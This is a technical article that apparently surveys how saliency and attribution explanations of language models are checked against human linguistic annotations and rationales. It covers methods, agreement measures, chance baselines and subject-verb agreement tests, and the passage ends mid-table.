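# Checking saliency and attribution explanations of language models against human linguistic annotations and rationales

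## Word-importance scores and the human annotations used to check them

Attribution methods, also called saliency methods, score each word of a text by how much it mattered to one output of a language model. Researchers use them because the calculation behind an output involves millions or billions of numbers, and no single step can be read as a reason for the output. The methods often disagree, and there are no known correct scores to compare them with. Researchers commonly check the scores by comparing the high-scoring words with words that people have marked in the same text, such as the subject of a verb or the phrases that led a reader to call a review favourable.

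### What a model takes in and puts out

A language model takes in text and outputs the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Tokens are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. After "The pictures of the cat", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is". A text classifier also takes in a sequence of tokens, but it outputs a probability for each of a few labels, such as positive, neutral and negative. Both kinds of model first turn each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The network transforms these lists layer by layer into a raw score for each possible output, called a logit, and a last step turns the logits into probabilities.

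To score tokens for one prediction, an analyst fixes the model, the text and one output value, then scores each token's contribution to that value. The scores hold only for that output, so a word that counts towards "positive" may count against "negative". The choice of output value matters a good deal with language models because a next word has to fit in several ways at once. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (Sarti, Chrupała and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of "The cat is", where a preference for "meowing" over "screaming" depends on meaning, not grammar. Many studies therefore score the difference between two candidates. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the logit of the verb form with the opposite grammatical number from the logit of the predicted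 form, so that whatever made both forms likely cancels out.

Many methods produce one score per number in a word's embedding, and the analyst has to combine these into one score per word. How the analyst combines them can affect the results. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, tried two ways of combining gradient scores and found one much worse than the other.

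### How the methods work

The attention weights in a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, already look like importance scores. At each position, an attention layer forms a weighted average of vectors from other positions. The weights are $\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})$, where $q_i$ and $k_j$ are vectors of length $d$ that the layer computes for positions $i$ and $j$, and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to one. Reading these weights as importance scores requires no extra computation. But a model has many layers with several sets of weights in each, and, as Arras and colleagues point out, the weights typically have no direct tie to one particular output. Researchers also dispute whether the weights explain predictions at all.

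The gradient method measures how sensitive the output score $S$ is to a token's embedding $x_t$. It takes the derivative of $S$ with respect to $x_t$, which gives the effect of a tiny change in each number of the embedding, and uses the norm of this gradient as the token's score, $R_t = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} S \rVert$. Gradient×input instead takes the dot product of the gradient and the embedding, $R_t = \nabla_{x_t} S \cdot x_t$. A linear model, $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, illustrates the reason for multiplying, since the gradient is just the weight $w_i$, while the product $w_i x_i$ is exactly what feature $i$ added to the total. Gradient×input scores can be negative, for tokens that count against the output.

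Both methods look only at the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and that can hide a feature altogether. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its single input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit for an output of 1. Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

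$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the feature in the example now receives a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, the change in output between baseline and input. For text, the baseline can be an embedding of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues derive the method from axioms that any attribution should satisfy. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a mathematical taxonomy of such methods, cautions that the derivations fix the class of attribution and the path in advance, so the method is well grounded but still relies on assumptions.

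SmoothGrad deals with a different weakness. Derivatives can swing sharply between inputs that a person could not tell apart, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, average them over $n$ noisy copies of the input:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{1}^{n} M(x + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2))$$

Here $M$ is the plain gradient and $\mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$ is random noise. Ding and Koehn apply the method to text by adding the noise to the word embeddings, with 30 noisy copies per prediction.

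Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced for images in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, starts from the output score and distributes it backwards through the network, one layer at a time. If neuron $j$ reached its value $z_j$ by adding up contributions $z_i w_{ij}$ from the neurons below, then neuron $i$ gets back a proportional part of $j$'s relevance:

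$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

In practice, a small constant keeps the denominator away from zero. Apart from some leakage into constant terms, total relevance stays the same at every layer, so the token scores add up to the output score. *What is relevant in a text document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2017) brought LRP to text and uses a picture of a car to explain how it differs from gradients. The gradient shows what would make the picture more or less car-like, while LRP shows what makes it a car in the first place. Transformers need extra rules for their attention and normalisation layers, which differ between variants of LRP. Some variants treat the attention weights as constants, while a later one, AttnLRP, also sends relevance back through the calculation that produced them.

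Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, needs only the model's inputs and outputs. The analyst deletes one token, runs the model again and takes the drop in output as the token's score, $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$. This works poorly when words are redundant. If either of two words would suffice for the prediction, deleting just one changes little, so both look unimportant. SHAP, a related method based on game theory, averages the effect of adding a word over many combinations of the other words.

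LIME also works from outside. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many copies of the text with random words missing, record the model's output $f(z)$ for each copy $z$, and fit a simple linear model $g$ to those outputs by minimising

$$\sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $z'$ lists which words are present in the copy and $\pi_x(z)$ gives more weight to copies close to the original. The coefficients of $g$ are the scores, with a cap on how many words may have one. Ribeiro and colleagues consider the method fairly robust to the randomness of the sample; *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees and treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook.

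### One sentence, several explanations

Given such different definitions, it would be odd if the methods always agreed. Ding and Koehn show a transformer predicting "are" after a passage ending in "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients each distributing importance differently over the words. Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, a software library for comparing attribution methods, print the actual numbers for a shorter text, "Great movie for a great nap!". A sentiment classifier missed the joke and gave the label "positive" a probability of 0.92. These are the scores of five methods for that label:

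| Token | SHAP | LIME | Gradient | Gradient×input | Integrated gradients (×input) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.12 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.17 | −0.09 | −0.15 |
| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.15 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.14 | 0.03 | −0.10 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.11 | −0.24 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.10 |

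According to SHAP, the classifier relied on the two occurrences of "great", and "nap" had no effect. According to LIME, "nap" was the main reason for a positive verdict and the second "great" was the main reason against one. Integrated gradients gives every token a negative score, which could happen if the baseline input scored even higher on "positive" than the sentence did. These explanations cannot all describe the same calculation well. Attanasio and colleagues deleted the words that each method scored highest and measured the drop in the probability of "positive". Averaged over several deletion sizes, the drop was 0.41 for SHAP's words and 0.01 for LIME's. SHAP therefore seems more accurate on this sentence, but one sentence is not enough to rank the methods.

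Two attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong. Take a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with both at 0 in the baseline and at 1 and 3 in the actual input. Integrated gradients credits the whole result to the first input, because it alone set the limit, while the Shapley calculation behind SHAP splits the credit evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective". Their larger concern was that no empirical test they could devise separated flaws in the model from flaws in the attribution method or side effects of altering the input. They therefore turned to axioms, while other researchers looked for a reference outside the model.

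### From object outlines to marked words

The idea of checking attributions against an outside reference came from computer vision. An attribution method for an image classifier produces a heatmap over the pixels, and people can say where the object is. Early studies therefore compared heatmaps with bounding boxes, the rectangles that annotators had drawn around the main object. For example, they computed the percentage of the attribution that fell inside the box. Researchers who had no reference judged by eye. Smilkov and colleagues, for example, looked through a random sample of 200 images to see whether the highlights stayed on the object.

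The procedure came from computer vision, and so did a doubt about it. Sundararajan and colleagues examined an image of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, and integrated gradients highlighted part of the leaf. A bounding-box test would count those pixels as mistakes because they lie outside the butterfly. But a classifier may well have learned that this butterfly tends to appear on leaves, in which case the heatmap was right and the box was a poor standard for judging it.

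Text has no equivalent of an object's outline in an image, and Ding and Koehn identify this as the main obstacle to testing language models' saliency explanations in the same way. Researchers have instead used annotations from very different sources.

Linguistic annotation records facts about the language of a text without reference to any model. Annotators mark parts of speech, the subject of each verb, which pronoun refers to which person, or how positive a phrase is. In the sentence about U.S. companies, the annotation identifies "companies" as the plural subject that requires "are", so a test can check that "companies" gets a high score and that the singular "Europe", which is closer to the verb, gets a lower one. Much of this material already exists, and where it does not, a parser (a program that analyses sentence structure) can replace the annotator, though it makes occasional errors.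 Arras and colleagues obtained some 29,000 test sentences this way. The annotation identifies the word that determines the verb form under the rules of grammar, but it does not show whether the model used that word to choose the verb.

A human rationale, unlike a linguistic annotation, is made with a decision in mind. The annotator reads a text, knows or chooses a label for it, and marks the words, phrases or sentences that justify the label. Rationales exist for film reviews, hateful posts and translations, among other kinds of text. In one of the translation collections that Sarti and colleagues use, people marked the words in the surrounding dialogue that decide whether an English "it" becomes "il" or "elle" in French. The line between rationales and linguistic annotations is not always sharp. For one well-known set of film reviews, Attanasio and colleagues use a rule of thumb to convert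 sentiment ratings of individual phrases into rationales, although the annotators who rated the phrases were not justifying a verdict on the whole review.

An eye-tracker, a camera that photographs the eye hundreds of times per second, records which words a reader looks at and for how long, without the reader having to mark anything. (In vision research, "saliency" often means the parts of an image that draw the eye first, which is one source of confusion about the word.) Because the data are collected during reading, they avoid the risk that people invent tidy reasons afterwards. But readers also spend more time on long and rare words, which take longer to process, whether or not those words matter to any judgement about the text. If a model's scores resemble gaze times, the model might be using the same evidence as the reader, or its scores might only reflect which words are hard to read.

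### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that people who treat a match between scores and human marks as proof that the scores are correct confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its output, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

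Suppose a shop trains a classifier to sort product reviews into good and bad, and nearly all the good reviews in its training data end with "Sent from our app". The classifier learns to use only the word "app". One explanation tool looks up each word in a dictionary of praise and blame and highlights "delightful" and "sturdy". Readers would find this explanation plausible, and it would overlap closely with human rationales, but it is unfaithful because the tool doesn't use the classifier at all. A second tool highlights "app". This explanation is faithful because the classifier relies on that word, even though no annotator would mark it as a reason to call a product good.

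Ribeiro and colleagues found something very close to the second case when they trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. The classifier got 94% of unseen messages right, but LIME's highest-scoring words included "Posting" and "Host", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. LIME would have scored lower against human rationales for highlighting these words, even though they revealed what was wrong with the classifier. The film review about the nap is similar. A person would mark "nap" as the word that shows the verdict, but the deletion results suggest that the classifier relied on "great".

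Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that plausible but unfaithful explanations may be the most dangerous kind. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. The judge is less likely to question the explanation if it reads well.

In experimental work, plausibility has come to mean something narrower than their definition. Sarti and colleagues, like many others, use it for the alignment between a model's high-scoring words and the words that annotators marked, which can be measured numerically in several ways. This overlap is easier to compute than how convincing an explanation is, but it is a proxy, because readers are not asked whether the explanation convinced them.

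Faithfulness is harder to measure because there is no readable record of the model's reasoning to compare the scores with. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rely on three assumptions. The first is that two models give the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, so a method that explains two such models differently is suspect. Ding and Koehn apply this assumption by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one and comparing the scores for both. The second is that when a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs, its reasoning is also similar. To test this kind of consistency, Ding and Koehn replace "nun" with "woman" and "son" with "boy" in a sentence that continues with "she", and check whether the pattern of scores stays the same. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others and contribute independently, which justifies deletion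 tests like the one on the nap review.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse these assumptions, and they consider criticism of the assumption about independent contributions justified. For example, "not" in "not good" hardly contributes on its own. They also think it is a mistake to treat faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation of a large network is an approximation that leaves things out, so a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs.

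## How agreement between scores and annotations is measured

An attribution method produces a number for every token, while a reference annotation only marks some of the words. Researchers have several ways of comparing the two, and the choice can decide whether an explanation looks good or bad. An invented example illustrates this. A language model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and predicts "are". The reference annotation marks "keys", the subject of the verb, and an attribution method gives these scores:

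| The | keys | to | the | cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.05 | 0.40 |

The method gives "keys" a high score, but it gives a higher one to "cabinet", which is singular and should not count in favour of "are".

### Ranks, shares and signs

In the pointing game, an explanation gets 1 if its highest-scoring token belongs to the reference and 0 if not. Here "cabinet" comes first, so the result is 0. Poerner, Schütze and Roth (2018) made early use of the pointing game on text in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement*. A more lenient version gives 1 if any of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens belongs to the reference. Arras and colleagues use $k = 2$, which makes the example a hit. The average over a dataset is the share of texts with a hit. A hit needs only one correct word near the top, so finding one word of a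 six-word reference counts as much as finding all six.

The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the best-placed reference token. Averaged over $N$ texts, this gives the mean reciprocal rank:

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_n}$$

In the example, "keys" ranks second, so the value is 0.5. No cut-off is necessary, but the measure is much more sensitive to changes near the top of the ranking. Falling from first to second place lowers the value by 0.5, while falling from fifth to sixth lowers it by about 0.03.

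Relevance mass accuracy, which comes from computer vision, also takes the size of the scores into account. It is the share of all positive scores that falls on the reference $G$:

$$\mathrm{RMA} = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} \max(R_i, 0)}{\sum_{i} \max(R_i, 0)}$$

The positive scores in the example add up to 0.85, and "keys" accounts for 0.30 of that, so the result is 0.35. This measure is fair only if the reference contains everything that should count in favour of the output. If the sentence began with "Those keys", a model could reasonably use "Those" as a sign of the plural, and an accurate explanation would score lower for showing this.

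Per-token accuracy treats the sign of each score as a yes-or-no answer. A positive score is correct inside the reference, and a zero or negative score is correct outside it:

$$\mathrm{PTA} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\bigl[(R_i > 0) = (i \in G)\bigr]$$

Only "keys" and the second "the" are correct, which gives 2/5. The 0.05 on "to" lowers the result as much as the 0.40 on "cabinet". This is a strict test, and on the subject-verb sentences of Arras and colleagues, even the best methods score near the 50% expected from random signs.

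### Selecting words and counting the overlap

Human rationales often contain several words, and the usual measures for them come from *ERASER*, a benchmark that combines seven datasets with rationales. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) thought requiring an exact match was too harsh, because one extra token prevents a match but doesn't usually change the meaning, so they give credit for partial overlap.

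For token F1, the analyst selects the $k$ highest-scoring tokens, $T$, and discards the rest of the ranking. Precision $P$ is the share of selected tokens that belong to the reference, and recall $R$ is the share of the reference that was found:

$$P = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}, \qquad R = \frac{|T \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

With $k = 2$, the selection is "cabinet" and "keys". Precision is 1/2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67. With $k = 1$, F1 would be 0, and with $k = 3$ it would be 0.5. F1 ignores the order within the selection, so ranking "cabinet" above "keys" doesn't lower the score when both are selected.

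Intersection over union (IOU) divides the number of tokens that the selection and the reference share by the number that either contains, $|T \cap G| / |T \cup G|$. For the two selected words this is 1/2. Like relevance mass, it comes from computer vision. What researchers then do with it varies more than the name suggests:

- DeYoung and colleagues compare spans, meaning unbroken stretches of text. A predicted span counts as a match if its IOU with a reference span is above 0.5, and they calculate an F1 from the matches. Here "keys" and "cabinet" are separate spans, one a perfect match and the other not, so the result is 0.67.
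- Attanasio and colleagues, in their ferret library, leave out the matching and average the plain IOU, which is 0.5 here.
- *A Fine-grained Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Neural NLP* (2022), which has English and Chinese rationales for three tasks, treats the selected words as a single set and counts a match from 0.5 upwards. The example gets a full 1.

Plain IOU and token F1 hold the same information for a single text, since $F_1 = 2\,\mathrm{IOU}/(1 + \mathrm{IOU})$. Applying a threshold to IOU discards much of that information. In the fine-grained benchmark, integrated gradients applied to RoBERTa-large reached a token F1 of 18.0% on English reading comprehension but an IOU-based F1 of 0.1%, because nearly all overlaps were below the threshold of one half and counted as zero. The benchmark's developers consider the thresholded measure too coarse for word-level rationales.

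The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) avoids a choice of $k$ by using every possible cut-off. The analyst moves down the ranking one token at a time, plots precision against recall and takes the area under the curve. Average precision is a common way to calculate that area. It is the mean of the precision values at the positions where a reference token appears:

$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{i \in G} P(\mathrm{rank}_i)$$

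"Keys" ranks second, where precision is 1/2, so average precision is 0.5. With a single reference token, average precision always equals the reciprocal rank. On short texts, the result can depend on the calculation method. Joining the points of the precision-recall curve with straight lines would give an area of 0.25 for the same ranking.

The table shows the results. The last column is the average over all the ways of shuffling the same five scores among the five words.

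| Measure | Example | Shuffled scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing game, top 1 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Pointing game, top 2 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Relevance mass accuracy | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Per-token accuracy | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Token F1, k = 2 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Plain IOU, k = 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Average precision | 0.50 | 0.46 |

In a sentence this short, a reciprocal rank of 0.5 is hardly better than chance. The relevance mass of 0.35, although lower, is further above its baseline.

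### How many words to select

Studies that need a cut-off have set $k$ to 1 or 2, to 5, to 10, or to a quarter of the average text length. Another common choice, which ferret uses, is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. This average may suit individual texts badly. If it is four words and the annotators marked only one word in a particular text, even an explanation that ranks that word first can't get an F1 above 0.4.

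Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2023), in *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods*, suspected that $k$ had received too little attention. Earlier studies had reached opposite conclusions about whether gradient methods or methods that delete words agree better with people. Kamp and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small transformer, to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. At least three annotators had marked the important words in each test pair, about four words on average. They compared six attribution methods with each other and with the annotators, using a measure they call agreement@k. It is the average share of methods that selected a token, taken over all tokens that at least one method selected.

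For two selections, agreement@k equals $(1 + \mathrm{IOU})/2$, so it ranges from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for identical choices. The "keys" example scores 0.75. An agreement of 0.61, which is typical of these experiments, corresponds to an IOU of only 0.22.

With a fixed $k$, SHAP and LIME agreed best with the annotators, while the gradient methods needed a larger $k$ to reach similar agreement. Kamp and colleagues then let $k$ vary from text to text by selecting each token whose score is higher than those of both neighbours and above the average for the text. In the example, where the average is 0.16, this rule selects "keys". It also selects "cabinet" if the last word can qualify without a right-hand neighbour. The rule selected an average of 4.5 tokens per text for SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients, and the advantage of SHAP and LIME disappeared. For gradient×input, letting $k$ vary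 improved agreement by 0.10 compared with $k = 1$ and by 0.02 compared with $k = 4$, but gave no improvement over values above 5.

A method that selects more words is more likely to agree with any other selection by chance. The same researchers tested for this a few months later in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024). They shuffled each method's scores within every text and measured how well the original agreed with its shuffled copy. For integrated gradients this agreement was 0.60, slightly higher than its agreement with the other methods (0.58 to 0.59). At least some of the earlier improvement therefore probably came from selecting more words. Part of the problem was negative scores, which lower the average and so allow weak peaks to be selected. When the researchers averaged only the positive scores, integrated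 gradients selected 3.5 tokens instead of 7.3, and every method agreed better with the others than with its shuffled copy.

In the 2024 paper, Kamp and colleagues also propose comparing phrases instead of words, because methods often choose different words within the same phrase. In nearly 2,000 two-word noun phrases like "the ships", the plain gradient almost always selected the noun, while gradient×input selected the article about half the time. If a phrase counts as selected whenever any of its words is, average agreement between methods rises from 0.61 to 0.69. However, phrases have little or no advantage over words when these figures are measured against shuffled baselines for the same variable $k$, which are 0.56 to 0.60 for words and 0.64 to 0.69 for phrases. The advantage looks much larger in the paper because Kamp and colleagues use random baselines of 0.54 for words and 0.57 for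 phrases, which they calculated for $k = 4$, and the variable $k$ selects more words. Comparing phrases also left agreement with the human rationales about the same.

A phrase-level measure would also be too coarse for some tests. It would count an explanation that selected "The" instead of "keys" as correct, even though "The" fits a singular noun just as well.

### Negative scores, word pieces and added tokens

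If the output under study is the difference between "are" and "is", "cabinet" could reasonably have a score of −0.40 instead of 0.40, since a singular noun is evidence for "is". "Keys" would then rank first by signed score, making the pointing game a hit, but "cabinet" would still rank first by absolute size, making it a miss. The signed ranking shows which words supported "are", and the absolute ranking shows which words had the largest effect in either direction. Human rationales usually mark reasons for a label, so the signed ranking is the closer equivalent, and ferret removes tokens with negative scores before it selects any. Gradient norms don't allow this distinction because they are never negative. If every word in the example had a gradient norm above zero, per-token accuracy would be 1/5, regardless of how the words ranked.

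Tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, complicate the comparison because people mark whole words, while models score tokens that may be only pieces of words. If a tokenizer splits "cabinet" into two pieces with scores of 0.25 and 0.15, "keys" becomes the highest-scoring token and the top-1 result changes from a miss to a hit. Adding the two scores together makes it a miss again. ferret instead counts every piece of a marked word as marked. How often words are split depends on the model. In the data of Arras and colleagues, the subject is a single token in 97% of the sentences for BERT, a transformer that reads text in both directions, and in 85% for GPT-2, which predicts the next word.

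Punctuation can put some methods at a disadvantage. In the 2024 experiments of Kamp and colleagues, about 10% of the top four tokens for integrated gradients and gradient×input were punctuation marks. The annotators could not mark punctuation, so these choices always count as errors. They may well be real errors, since almost every text in the dataset contains two full stops, which can hardly help a model tell the labels apart. Kamp and colleagues suggest that the methods may be finding the approximate location of the important words but not the exact token.

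Tokenizers also add markers, for example at the start of the text. Arras and colleagues found that ALTI-Logit, a method that divides the output score among the tokens much as LRP does, gives the opening marker a high score in Meta's Llama 3 language models. If such a marker had a score of 0.60 in the "keys" example, the top-2 result would become a miss, the reciprocal rank would fall to 0.33 and relevance mass would fall to 0.21. Removing the marker before the comparison would restore the old values, but if the model uses the marker, removing it hides part of the explanation.

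### Comparing with chance

The longer the reference is in relation to the text, the easier it is to hit. For AUPRC, random scores reach roughly the share of tokens that people marked. DeYoung and colleagues report random baselines for all their datasets, and these differ enormously:

| Dataset | Random scores | Attention | Gradient | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of clinical trials | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
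| Film reviews | 0.259 | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 |

LIME's highest value in the table is 0.544, on the commonsense questions, but this is below chance. Its 0.513 on the sentence pairs is a much better result.

Token F1 has the same problem. The fine-grained benchmark selects a number of tokens equal to the length of the text multiplied by the average share of words that annotators marked. If that share is $p$, random selection gets an F1 of about $p$. For English sentence similarity, annotators marked 50% of the words, and integrated gradients on RoBERTa-base reached an F1 of 0.53, hardly more than chance. For reading comprehension, they marked 10%, and the same method and model reached 0.42. The F1 values alone therefore make the method look better on sentence similarity, although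 it exceeded chance by much more on reading comprehension.

When a text contains several independent reasons for a label, the length of the reference depends on whether it includes one reason or all of them. A film review might praise the dialogue in one clause and the music in another, and a model might need only one of these to predict the label. The fine-grained benchmark stores such reasons as separate sets and compares the explanation with the set it matches best. Scoring against all the marked words together would lower the recall of an explanation that identifies just one sufficient reason. But choosing the best of several sets also makes a lucky match more likely, so random scores should be compared with their best-matching set too.

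Random baselines differ between models even on the same sentences. On Arras and colleagues' sentences, random scores get a top-2 hit in 8% of cases for BERT and 28% for GPT-2. They attribute the gap to the tokenizers, but it probably comes mostly from input length, because BERT gets the whole sentence, about 30 tokens on average, while GPT-2 gets only the part before the verb, about 11.

Random scores are also easy to beat, because annotations tend to fall in predictable places. A positional baseline uses only a word's place in the text, for example by giving the highest score to the first noun. Such a rule could do well on sentences where the subject comes early, without any information about the model. In e-SNLI, the instructions create a pattern. If the two sentences neither agreed nor conflicted, annotators could mark words only in the second one, so a rule that ignores the first sentence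 would beat random scores on those pairs. Arras and colleagues compare their methods with random scores but not with a positional rule, so we can't determine from their results how much of the agreement word order alone would explain.

### Toolkits

Researchers can use the ferret library instead of programming all of this themselves. It calculates IOU, token F1 and AUPRC for text classifiers, along with three measures of faithfulness, and includes several annotated datasets. In a demonstration on ten hateful posts, Attanasio and colleagues found that the gradient method agreed best with the annotators, followed by SHAP.

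*EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent toolkit, built partly on ferret, with eight attribution methods and three datasets: film reviews, hateful posts and e-SNLI. On the full set of film reviews, SHAP agreed best with the human rationales, while DeepLIFT, which compares a model's internal values with those for a neutral input, had the best overall faithfulness scores. The agreement measures have the same names as in ferret, apart from "IOU-F1", but their definitions differ slightly. Dhaini and colleagues use the 50% threshold and calculate an F1 from the matches, so their IOU results are not comparable with ferret's plain averages.

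Ferret and EvalxNLP are both for classification. Neither lists random scores among its built-in methods, so users have to add that baseline themselves. For models that generate text, Dhaini and colleagues point to Inseq, which produces attribution scores but has no built-in measures for evaluating them. Captum, a general library with 22 attribution methods, has two evaluation measures, but neither compares scores with human annotations. Researchers who want the pointing game, the reciprocal rank or relevance mass for next-word predictions therefore need other code, such as the code Arras and colleagues wrote for their benchmark.

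## Grammatical agreement as a reference

An English verb in the present tense has to match its subject in number. "The keys to the cabinet are on the table" needs "are" because "keys" is plural, whatever other nouns the sentence contains. Readers are unlikely to disagree about which word determines the verb's form, whereas they may mark different words as the reason a film review is favourable. The reference also requires little new annotation, because linguists have already marked the structure of many thousands of sentences by hand in collections called treebanks, and a parser can find the subject of a verb in other text. Researchers can then pick sentences that a model is unlikely to get right by accident, such as those where a noun with the wrong number, like "cabinet", stands directly before the verb.

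Tests of this kind assume that if a model reliably chooses the right verb form, it takes the number from the subject. This assumption looked reasonable in 2016, when Linzen and colleagues showed that a small network could predict a verb's number from the preceding words with over 99% accuracy.

### Is the subject the highest-scoring word?

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, used this prediction task to test attribution methods. They took Wikipedia sentences from Linzen and colleagues' collection, cut each one off before the verb and trained four networks to predict whether the verb would be singular or plural. All four were recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a summary of what they have read. Transformers have since largely replaced recurrent networks, and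 these four were small even for 2018, with 50 numbers for each word and 50 for the summary. They were also not language models, since they only chose between two labels.

Poerner and colleagues used two versions of the pointing game. In the first, an explanation gets a hit if its highest-scoring word is the subject, and only cases where the network predicted correctly are counted. In the second, which also covers wrong predictions, an explanation gets a hit if its highest-scoring word is a noun with the number that the network predicted. One of their examples is "the link provided by the editor above", followed by "encourages". An explanation that scores "link" highest gets both hits, while one that scores "editor" highest gets only the second, because "editor" is singular but not the subject.

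The table gives the lowest and highest result across the four networks. LIMSSE is a variant of LIME that Poerner and colleagues designed for text.

| Method | Subject on top, correct predictions | Noun with predicted number on top, correct predictions | Noun with predicted number on top, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.86–0.91 | 0.91–0.95 | 0.52–0.63 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.85–0.91 | 0.90–0.95 | 0.52–0.63 |
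| Occlusion, one word at a time | 0.85–0.91 | 0.88–0.94 | 0.44–0.50 |
| Gradient×input | 0.56–0.81 | 0.59–0.85 | 0.34–0.46 |
| Gradient norm | 0.19–0.63 | 0.22–0.73 | 0.09–0.19 |
| LIMSSE | 0.62–0.67 | 0.74–0.82 | 0.52–0.55 |
| Always the word before the verb | 0.66–0.67 | 0.76–0.77 | 0.21–0.27 |
| Random word | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.12–0.13 |

Picking the word before the verb finds the subject two thirds of the time, because most of these sentences are easy. A method therefore has to score above 0.67, not just above 0.27, for its result to be evidence about the network. LRP, DeepLIFT and occlusion clearly score above 0.67, but the gradient norm does not, and on two of the networks it is worse than a random choice.

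LIMSSE does no better than choosing the word before the verb because it tests only short pieces of the text. It runs the network on sequences of one to six consecutive words and fits a linear model to the outputs. If the subject is more than six words from the end of the text, no sequence contains both, and the network processes each sequence as if it were the whole beginning of a sentence. In one sentence, more than ten words separate the subject "information" from the verb "is", and LIMSSE highlighted singular nouns whatever their grammatical role. On wrong predictions, LIMSSE does about as well as LRP, perhaps because the noun that caused the error is often close to the verb.

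Replacing a word with an empty placeholder ranked the subject as the most important word in 85% to 91% of cases, while deleting the word did so in only 79% to 81%. Poerner and colleagues assume that deletion damages the sentence's structure more.

### When the model has another way to find the number

Poerner and colleagues assumed that the networks used the subject, and judged the attribution methods by whether they found it. Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, ran almost the same test, but assumed that LRP describes the model accurately and asked whether the model really matches verbs with their subjects. The model was a 2018 LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it keeps and forgets, trained on Wikipedia to predict the next word. Hao applied LRP to the difference between the model's scores for the two verb forms, such as "are" and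 "is".

The sentences came from templates that Marvin and Linzen wrote in 2018. Each template has a fixed structure, so Hao could compare structures. The table shows how often the model preferred the correct verb form and how often the subject had the largest absolute score. The last column, which is not from Hao, is 1 divided by the number of slots in the template, or roughly how often a random choice would pick the subject.

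| Example | Correct verb form | Subject on top | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The **senators** *laugh* | 100% | 65% | 50% |
| The mechanic said the **manager** *laughs* | 96% | 55% | 20% |
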